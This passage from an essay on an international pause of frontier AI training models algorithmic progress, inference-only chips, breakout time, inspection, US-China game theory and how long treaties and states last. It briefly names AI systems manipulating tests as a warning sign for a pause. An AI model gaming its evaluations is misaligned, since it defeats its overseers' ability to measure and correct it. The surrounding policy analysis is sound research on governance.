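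In their 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that chips also matter because some better algorithms bring larger gains at larger scales. They started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The main innovations they tested on small models accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and others described in the literature added less than another 10-fold. Much of the remainder came from changes whose benefits grow with scale, above all the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer.

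This would help a pause last longer, because each improvement lets a cheat use a smaller training run, where later improvements help less. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the yearly fall in the compute needed shrinks smoothly from 3-fold at today's scale to 1.5-fold at the scale of the 16-chip cluster. The limit then lasts about 11 years, instead of the 7 it would last if the fall stayed 3-fold. Researchers who had only small clusters might also overlook the next advance like the transformer, because its advantage would hardly show in their experiments. But a single method that works well at small scale would be enough to end the pause early.

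Secrecy about training methods would also help the limits hold back capabilities. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute explains most of the progress at the frontier. Over the period it covers, the largest training runs grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements that all developers shared made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Developers' private methods differ so much that one developer may need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. If efficiency improved 3-fold a year, someone who broke the limits using the least efficient methods would be almost four years behind. But a government that broke them might use its own companies' best methods.

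There are also reasons to expect progress to continue. Epoch AI thinks most of the gains may come from better training data, and people could keep using existing models to write and filter data during a pause. Existing models could also search for better methods. Chen and colleagues' agents needed only one chip and about half an hour for each trial, and researchers could use the same setup for goals other than alignment.

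Halving the pace of progress would double every time in the table, and cutting it to a quarter would quadruple them. The limit of 16 chips would last ten years only if the compute needed fell no faster than about 2.2-fold a year. It would last thirty years only if that rate stayed below 1.3-fold, and a century only if the fall was less than 8 percent a year. A shortage of chips might slow progress enough for the limit to last ten years. The other two rates are so far below anything researchers have measured that a halt lasting decades would almost certainly need a research ban like MIRI's as well.

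### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper that proposes building a pause into the chips. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote it, described it to Nautilus as a stop to frontier training for perhaps ten years. In a summary for Mint, they and an economist on the team claim that a pause could continue "for a decade or more," depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

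The proposal relies on a difference between training a model and running it (inference). During inference, data passes through the network once for each piece of output, and the parameters stay fixed. During training, the chips must also work backward through the network, calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and store the new values. Large training runs repeat this across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. A chip can therefore lack much of what training needs and still be excellent for inference.

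Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Some of these could run any model that had passed a safety standard. Others would have one approved model's design and parameters built permanently into the circuits. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. People could still use AI and companies could still sell it, but neither humans nor AI systems could use the new chips to train a successor, so recursive self-improvement through new models would stop.

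Chips with a built-in model already exist. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto startup Taalas that has Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built in. Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, while drawing about 200 watts. Nobody has published an independent test. Such chips have had a small market because developers replace their best models every few months and the chips become outdated, a drawback that a pause would remove.

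The HC1 is still a long way from what the plan needs. It holds Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, so at the same density a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips. The HC1 also accepts small add-on files that adjust the model's behavior, so its owner can still partly customize it. Removing that feature would prevent such changes, but if researchers found a dangerous fault after factories had built a model into millions of chips, they could not retrain it.

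The authors think cheating would be hard to hide because frontier training is so large. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A cheater would have to divert that many chips and convince the world that they were being used for something else, such as serving customers. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. The plan would also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves," where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work.

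The plan requires that Washington and Beijing both want the pause, provided each can verify that the other is complying. Inspectors must strictly monitor chip factories and find the vast majority of existing chips, which they must watch until the owners retire them. Retiring the chips could take years because the factories would first have to switch to new designs. According to the paper, companies whose models were already approved could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

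The claim that a pause could last a decade depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress and the number of training-capable chips that one group could hide. The table gives the fastest yearly fall in required compute at which a pause could still last ten years, under the same assumptions as before. The last column covers the case where present models are tolerable and the danger begins at a capability that needs 100 times as much compute.

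| Hidden H100s | If the danger begins at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | If it begins at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.2-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 1,000 | 1.4-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 10,000 | 1.15-fold | 1.8-fold |

If algorithmic progress continues at its historical rate of about 3-fold, the plan lasts a decade only in the top right cell, where inspectors find nearly everything and today's frontier is safe. In every other cell, the pause itself would have to slow algorithmic progress. It might, because researchers would lose most of the chips they use for large experiments. The paper also discusses runs well beyond Astra's scale, so the last column is closer to the scenario it describes. Ten years is therefore possible, but it is closer to the best case than to a safe planning assumption. One advantage of stopping chip production, instead of only limiting training runs, is that hidden chips would wear out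 over a decade and their owners could not easily replace them.

Even a perfect ban on training would not stop capabilities from improving. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that rules based on the scale of pretraining become much less effective when developers improve results by letting models reason for longer. Inference-only chips would make longer reasoning cheaper. Users would also build better tools around the approved models, and years into the ban might get them to do work that nobody had thought possible when it began.

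### Why breakout time shrinks

The same improvement in existing models shortens breakout time, which is how long a government breaking the agreement would need to build the forbidden system. Other governments can notice, argue and respond if breakout takes three years, but if it takes three months, they may not discover the project until it is finished.

If a secret project needs four years of research at the pace of unaided people, followed by six months of training, breakout takes four and a half years. AI that doubles the speed of research cuts this to two and a half years, and AI that makes research five times as fast cuts it to about 16 months. If, with that fivefold speedup, the permitted models are also already halfway to the forbidden capability, only two years of research at the unaided pace remain, and breakout takes about 11 months. A higher limit therefore shortens breakout time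 in two ways, because a better permitted model leaves less research to do and speeds up the research that remains.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Texas A&M economist Gan (2026) models how the time to respond changes during a pause, using a leading country and a follower six months behind. Learning from the leader at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress, and the follower's own research accounts for the rest. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of 6.

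In Gan's example, if both countries pause for two years and the follower then resumes in secret, it catches up in 5.7 months. It starts from the same capability as before but with far more chips, because compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, although neither country uses it to improve its models. The faster the follower could catch up, the more monitoring is needed to deter it. After 18.9 months of the pause, adequate monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months. If the cost stays the same but both countries commit to verified safety research, the limit is 25.5 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

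These dates are not forecasts, because Gan takes many of the inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumes others, including what each country would gain or lose. The mechanism is more credible than the dates, and it shows why stopping chip production matters. A pause that let companies keep filling data centers with chips would get more fragile every month even if everyone obeyed it. A freeze on chips would not entirely prevent this, because methods could still improve. In Gan's example, compute grows 4-fold a year. If methods improved 3-fold a year during a freeze, a cheat who knew them would gain almost as much as from that growth in compute.

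Negotiators could choose the limits with breakout time in mind, as they did for Iran. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to get enough material for a bomb, at a year or more. An AI agreement could aim for an estimated three years, so that a year would remain even if the estimate were two years too high. Governments could reach that target by allowing capable models and few chips, or weaker models and more chips. If someone published a much more efficient training method, governments would have to tighten one of these limits, and could even require companies to delete their strongest models. This is harder than managing uranium, because nobody can calculate how much research separates a model from a dangerous one. Companies would also be reluctant to delete products worth billions of dollars on the basis of an estimate.

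### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are being used for and what researchers are working on. Sales and tax records help locate the chips. Fithian told Nautilus that a business which buys $10 million of computers has a strong reason to report them, since it would otherwise lose large tax deductions. But a small error in the count could matter. For illustration, if the world had 10 million H100-equivalents, a census that found 99 percent of them would miss 100,000. A single owner of all the missing chips could carry out the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. The same chips would be much less dangerous if they were split among a thousand owners with 100 each.

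Checking what a chip is doing is harder, because its owner may have good reasons to keep the work private. Researchers are developing tools that could confirm, without revealing a data center's code or its customers' data, that it is not training a model. Fithian says these tools will probably take some time to become reliable. Until then, inspectors could check that owners have set up their chips so that large-scale training is impractical.

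AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't need to wait for better tools. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. A large training run involves many people over several months, so it would be hard to hide from inspectors working alongside them. The inspectors could also notice forbidden research, which counting chips would not reveal. However, they would learn many trade secrets and could watch only the laboratories they knew about.

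Limits on training become harder to enforce as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls 3-fold a year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 after three years and about 400 after five. At 6-fold, it would take about 460 after three years and 13 after five. Human inspectors and tax records could probably expose a project that used 100,000 chips, but few governments could be sure of finding one that used 13. If an agreement began with simple inspections, governments would therefore have to spend its early years developing better ones and holding back research on training that needs less compute, before the projects they needed to catch became too small to detect.

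## Whether rival states would agree and comply

Inspectors can enter only the countries that let them in, so the time an agreement gains depends on how far behind the most advanced developer outside the agreement is and how fast it advances once the leading developers have stopped.

### Time gained by different coalitions

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American stop alone would gain about six months, and that a joint American and Chinese stop without wider enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Newer measurements support the first figure. On the index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

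The gap may have narrowed since. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, because most Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, as Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. One of these is Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counts 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so the results probably overstate its model's abilities.

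President Trump believes the lead is much longer. "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," he told reporters in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He gave no measurement to support this estimate. If he is wrong, a one-year American pause that he thought was safe would let China take the lead.

These figures all concern how soon an outsider would reach today's frontier. How much later superintelligence would arrive is a different question. Suppose that the leader needs *D* years to get from today's frontier to superintelligence, that the outsider is *L* years behind, and that once the leader stops, the outsider advances at *v* times the leader's former speed. Superintelligence then arrives after (*D* + *L*)/*v* years, so the stop gains

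(*D* + *L*)/*v* − *D*

years. The table assumes, only for illustration, that *D* is two years.

| Outsider's lag | Gain at the leader's speed | At half the speed | At a quarter of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2.7 years | 7.3 years |
| 7 months | 7 months | 3.2 years | 8.3 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 6 years | 14 years |

The outsider's speed matters more than its lag, and there are good reasons to expect the outsider to slow down. It would no longer have a leader to copy, and the lack of one doubled the time it took to catch up in Gan's model. It would also have fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

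But Chinese developers have kept close to the frontier despite that handicap, and Beijing might spend far more if it saw a chance to win. If the outsider advanced 20 percent faster than the leader had, a stop would gain less than two months from a seven-month lag. Washington therefore would not know before trying whether an American stop would gain several years or almost nothing.

If China stopped too, the next developer would be much further behind and have far fewer chips. It could still start from a downloaded model only a few months behind the frontier, so a delay of a couple of years looks somewhat optimistic. But few better open models would be released after that if Chinese companies stopped training them.

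A coalition without either superpower would do little directly, because its members do not build frontier models. But companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany dominate advanced chipmaking, and their governments could in principle slow all frontier AI development by withholding machines, memory and chips that both superpowers need. These governments depend on the United States for defense, so they are unlikely to try this against its wishes.

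### When a promise is enough and when it is not

Carlsmith's example, described earlier, showed that a country may prefer to go slowly if its rival does too. Whether it has this preference depends on how dangerous its leaders think AI is.

Suppose that two rival countries each value winning the race at 1, losing it at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0. If there is no catastrophe, mutual restraint is worth 0.6 to each country. A race between them is also worth 0.6 on average, because each has an even chance of winning. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one country races or both do, and that mutual restraint reduces it by four-fifths. Each value in the table is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value of the outcome if it is avoided.

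| Risk if anyone races | Both restrain | Race while the rival restrains | Restrain while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

At a risk of 10 percent, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Yet both would be slightly better off if both restrained themselves than if both raced (0.59 against 0.54). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone fails because neither side has a reason to keep it.

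Punishment can lower the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If the only consequence of getting caught is that the rival starts racing too, a state caught cheating gets 0.54 instead of 0.90, and inspectors have to catch at least 87 percent of violations. If the rival also sabotages the project, leaving the cheating state as badly off as if it had lost the race, 43 percent is enough. This is the argument for the sanctions and military threats in MIRI's draft.

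At 50 percent the game changes. Each country now prefers restraint if its rival also restrains itself (0.54 against 0.50), but racing is still better than being the only one to stop. This is an assurance game. Neither country wants to cheat, so inspectors have a different job, which is to convince each government that the other has really stopped. A government should restrain itself if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability above

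(*P* − *S*) / [(*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)]

where *R*, *T*, *S* and *P* are the four values in a row, from left to right. That works out at 83 percent when the risk is 50 percent, 36 percent when it is 70, and 4 percent when it is 95. Yudkowsky and Soares expect few defections because they have something like the bottom row in mind.

With these values, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk passes about 45 percent. That threshold falls to 24 percent if a country minds defeat less, valuing its rival's victory at 0.6 and the shared world at 0.8. It rises to 77 percent if the country believes restraint would remove only a fifth of the risk, because alignment researchers would make little use of the extra time. Evidence that a delay produces useful research would therefore make a treaty easier to keep, as well as more worthwhile.

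Many AI researchers put the risk at around 10 percent. Leaders who share that estimate are well within the range where the race is a prisoner's dilemma, unless they also care about people in other countries or future generations. An assurance game fails if even one government is unworried, because its rival can predict that it will race. Both then race, even though the worried government would have kept an agreement.

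Shlomit Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (September 2026) proposes a way to negotiate with governments that are not worried yet. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, starts from the logic of the assurance game, in which restraint is rational only for a side confident that the other is also bound. The United States and China would agree beforehand on warning signs rather than negotiate a speed limit. These could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in the use of chips. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

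An agreement that takes effect only when certain warning signs appear is more realistic than a treaty that takes effect at once, because a leader who thinks the danger is remote loses little by signing it. But each government would later have to accept that the signs had appeared, and the most important ones would appear inside private companies. METR's findings at Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face arguably already meet two of Wagman's criteria. If the governments could not agree on whether those events count, the agreement would not take effect when it was meant to.

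### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by the end of 2026

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks that included AI. China's commerce ministry called these the countries' first dialogue on AI, although officials from both governments had held one in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly, two days before the leaders' summit in Washington, that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

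The summit produced two short official texts, both printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both texts, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round in or by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither text mentions a limit on training. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Trump said the next day that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind.

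In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, and to set up the alert channel. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

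Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so its report is a good guide to the position Beijing wants people to think it holds. The same day, Trump promised Pacific Rim leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

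A day later, back in Washington, Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super", so he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent added that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has described how anyone would monitor it.

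Trump's statements are less contradictory than they seem, because he objects to international bodies that could constrain the United States, and a deal between two presidents is not such a body. MIRI's draft would also leave the important decisions to the US and Chinese governments. But in September and November the two governments took only the first step on MIRI's gradual route, and each later step requires something that neither has offered.

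The dispute over chips, however, makes agreement harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which had let Chinese companies rent abroad what they could not buy. Beijing threatened countermeasures, and the meeting brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The controls slow China down, which makes an American pause less risky, but they also give Beijing reason to suspect that any limit on computing power is meant to keep China behind. A freeze at present levels would confirm that suspicion unless China received something in return.

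At home, the US government relies on companies' promises. In late September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord does not call for a slowdown, but auditors with real access could later help verify one.

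American policy may change before China's does. Trump has two years left in office, and some members of Congress want much stricter limits on AI than he does. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The next president might accept such limits, but Beijing also has to consider whether that president would keep Trump's promises.

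### The United Nations and the smaller powers

Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) opens by summarizing the week of the September summit, which was also the United Nations' busiest yet on AI. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better incident reporting.

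Almost everyone in these debates, including Xi, favors human control, but a government can endorse that principle without stopping any training runs. The Security Council could in theory impose binding limits, though the United States and China can each veto them.

Many countries without frontier companies are also more worried about being excluded from AI than about how fast it develops. Pakistan told the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". It is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. The organization promises to share AI with the developing world. A treaty like MIRI's would require these countries to register their chips and accept inspections. In exchange, they would probably want access to existing models and data centers,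 and MIRI's draft provides for something like this.

Aguirre suggests that a smaller country acting alone could bar companies from its market if they do not meet basic safety requirements. Exclusion from a large market such as the European Union could be expensive for a developer. This would be less effective against a company using its best models internally to build their successors, because it can postpone selling them.

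The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to negotiate an international AI "pact" before the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. He needs the United States and China to agree, and few people know what the pact would contain, according to the Greek news site Enikos's summary of Politico's reporting. If Amodei and Christiano are right about the dangers of 2027, the summit may come too late for the systems that worry them most.

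### How earlier agreements and moratoria fared

States and scientists have agreed to hold back dangerous technologies before, sometimes for decades.

| Agreement | Duration | Who broke or left it | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | November 1958 to September 1961 | The Soviet Union; France never joined and tested in 1960 | Moscow announced it just beforehand |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Iraq and Libya cheated; North Korea cheated, then left in 2003 | Inspections, intelligence services and, in Iraq, a lost war |
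| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union, from the start | An anthrax leak in 1979, then a defector in 1989 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Since 1989 | Factories in eastern China, from about 2012 | Scientists measured the gas in the air |
| Asilomar moratorium on recombinant DNA | July 1974 to February 1975 | No known violation | – |
| Restraint on human germline editing | Since about 2015 | He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, in 2018 | A journalist found the trial's records |

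The nuclear test moratorium is the closest precedent for a pause between rivals who distrust each other. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva, but they had no inspectors and no written agreement on what they could do in the meantime. Soviet engineers secretly prepared a new series of tests, and two months after Moscow resumed testing, they set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States also interpreted the moratorium loosely. Physicists at Los Alamos ran tiny experiments that released a trace of nuclear energy, but Eisenhower's government did not count them as tests.

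A pause in AI training would be open to the same abuse, since a company can collect chips, data and better methods without training anything. Violations would also be harder to detect. A training run gives off little except heat, whereas foreign instruments can pick up a large nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometers away, so nobody could have resumed major tests unnoticed.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when rivals ban weapons without a way to verify compliance. The Soviet Union helped to found the treaty and, at about the same time, set up a new weapons program behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. At its height the program employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could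 not prove it. They learned the program's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992.

A closed state kept a biological weapons program far larger than any AI company's research staff mostly hidden for about 15 years, which weakens the hope that whistleblowers will expose a secret AI project. Biological weapons also resemble AI in that the same equipment serves peaceful and forbidden purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention never had inspectors, but inspectors would have more to look for with AI, because a project on the present scale needs much more electricity and many more imported parts than a vaccine factory.

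Fear seems to have mattered as well as ambition. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief, later said that he had believed the United States was running a similar program until he toured abandoned American facilities in 1991. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. If enough Soviet leaders shared Alibek's belief, both countries could have benefited from inspections that confirmed the program had ended, as in the assurance game. Other Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons regardless.

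The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done much better than people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them now, and three of those never joined the treaty. The treaty relies on inspectors tracking a rare material, much as MIRI's plan relies on tracking chips. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear center while scientists worked on a bomb in buildings the inspectors were not shown. After the Gulf War exposed this, the inspectors' agency obtained wider powers.

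The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that had the bomb first keep it, so they gain by stopping others and give up very little. It is therefore decent evidence that the United States and China, if they agreed, could hold most other countries back for decades, but little evidence that they would restrain themselves. North Korea still built the bomb, and a similar failure would matter more for AI, because the world has survived North Korea's nuclear weapons but might not survive even one misaligned superintelligence.

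The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these agreements. Its members have phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, richer countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, as MIRI proposes for chips. When factories in eastern China started making a banned gas again, scientists noticed that its concentration was falling more slowly than expected. They published this finding in 2018, about six years after the emissions began to rise, and Chinese officials then shut down much of the illegal production.

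Inspectors could not monitor an AI agreement by sampling the atmosphere, as they can with the ozone treaty, and superintelligence has no harmless substitute, although narrower AI might provide some of the benefits. Slow detection is a more worrying problem. The ozone layer can recover from six years of cheating with a modest delay, but a hidden AI project with a breakout time of one or two years would be finished long before anyone published a paper about it.

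Scientists have also restrained themselves without waiting for governments. In 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might spread disease. Laboratories complied until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules seven months later. The rules loosened over the following years as the experiments proved safer than biologists had feared. The field was small, its members knew one another, public agencies paid for most of the work, and no government was racing another to do it first. AI research had some of these features in 2010 and has almost none now. The Asilomar pause is a better model for a company's decision to wait a few months than for a treaty.

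The restraint on germline editing, which changes the DNA that a child will pass on to its descendants, has lasted longer with less organization. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until it was safe and had broad public support. Three years later, He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no rush of imitators followed. Few parents need the technique and no army wants it, so there was little to gain by defying the consensus, yet one man with a small team still did. A single violation is tolerable when the harm falls on a few families, but a halt on superintelligence has to prevent the first violation.

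In none of these cases did two rivals each give up a technology that they expected to decide which of them would dominate the world, and then prove to each other that they had done so. But the cases do suggest that such rivals can agree to limit what each can detect from outside the other's territory. In 1963, two years after the test moratorium collapsed, Washington, London and Moscow banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions this way. They left out underground tests, partly because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The three governments kept to the ban, but went on improving their weapons through underground tests for almost three decades. A similar AI agreement would cover the giant training runs that each side can detect for itself, but leave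 out the small ones, which algorithmic progress makes more dangerous every year.

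## How long treaties, states and a world government last

An agreement between the United States and China would have to last as long as alignment researchers needed, and five years might not be enough. If an institution has the same risk of collapse *h* every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

| Yearly risk of collapse | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
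| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk has to be below 0.07 percent, or about one in 1,400.

Nobody can establish from one institution's record that its yearly risk of collapse is very small. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years, but a treaty with a yearly risk of 1 percent would have a 57 percent chance of lasting that long, and one with a yearly risk of 5 percent would have a 6 percent chance. People also tend to cite this treaty because it lasted.

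Uncertainty about an institution's yearly risk of ending makes long survival more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose a new institution is equally likely to be fragile, with a yearly risk of 5 percent, or robust, with a risk of 0.1 percent. The average is about 2.6 percent, and a constant risk at that level would give it an 8 percent chance of lasting a century. Its actual chance is about 46 percent, almost entirely because it may be robust. If it survived for 30 years, the probability that it was robust would rise to about 82 percent.

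### The record of national constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to trace every written constitution of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They counted 792. Governments had replaced 518 of these and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. Their statistical method, also used to study how long medical patients live, accounts for constitutions that have not ended yet.

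By one estimate, half of all constitutions last no more than 18 years, and only 19 percent last 50. About 7 percent last less than two years. Constitutions in Western Europe last 32 years on average, and those in Latin America about 12. The Dominican Republic has written 29 since 1844.

These lifespans imply a yearly risk of ending of 3 to 4 percent. In I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins quotes lower rates from the team's later book, with the risk peaking at 2.7 percent at age 15 and falling to about 2 percent by age 50. These rates do not quite fit the summary in that book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, which says half of constitutions reach age 19. If the risk never exceeded 2.7 percent, at least about 60 percent would. A range of 2 to 4 percent covers both estimates and would give an institution a 29 to 55 percent chance of lasting 30 years and a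 2 to 13 percent chance of lasting a century.

Elkins and colleagues think the main threat to a constitution is an ambitious leader who sees it as an obstacle, especially during a war or another crisis. Such a leader can obey the constitution, amend it, get a court to reinterpret it, or abandon it. They also found that constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend and when the public had a part in adopting them. MIRI's draft treaty is rigid by this standard, because both the United States and China must agree to any amendment. A government that could not get a change it wanted would have to accept the treaty as it is or withdraw.

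An AI treaty could be more or less likely to end than its members' constitutions. It could survive a change of constitution, because the replacement often keeps much of the old text and a new government usually inherits its predecessor's treaties, as Russia did after the Soviet Union broke up. But a leader can also leave a treaty without changing the constitution, as George W. Bush did when he took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

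### The record of empires and premodern states

Empires have lasted much longer than constitutions. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, which lasted 220 years on average. He found that their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution, in which an old empire is as likely to collapse next year as a young one. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and their median lifetime was 210 years, close to the 207 years that an exponential distribution with the same average predicts.

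The two averages imply yearly risks of about 0.45 and 0.34 percent. At those rates, an empire has a 63 to 71 percent chance of lasting a century, but only a 1 to 3.5 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that age does matter. Across hundreds of premodern states (324, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*), the risk of a state ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. If this is right, a young state is safer than the average suggests, which would help a halt of a few decades but not a long reflection lasting centuries. Constitutions, by contrast, often fail when they are new. A new world government would be a new state with a new constitution, so these findings don't show whether its first decades would be its safest or its most dangerous.

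These samples are all imperfect guides to how long a world government would last, because no world government has ever existed. The constitutions and empires all existed alongside rival states, and most of the empires were agrarian. Historians also reserve the word "empire" for states that grew large, so the samples of empires leave out many attempts that failed early.

The empires' records also make a halt look easier to sustain than it would be, because an empire that loses a distant province still counts as alive in Ciliberti's data. He measured each empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered, and found that empires lasting more than three centuries typically shrank a good deal before the end. A halt could fail if a lost province built a superintelligence, even if the rest of the world government lasted another century.

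### Which causes of collapse a world government would remove

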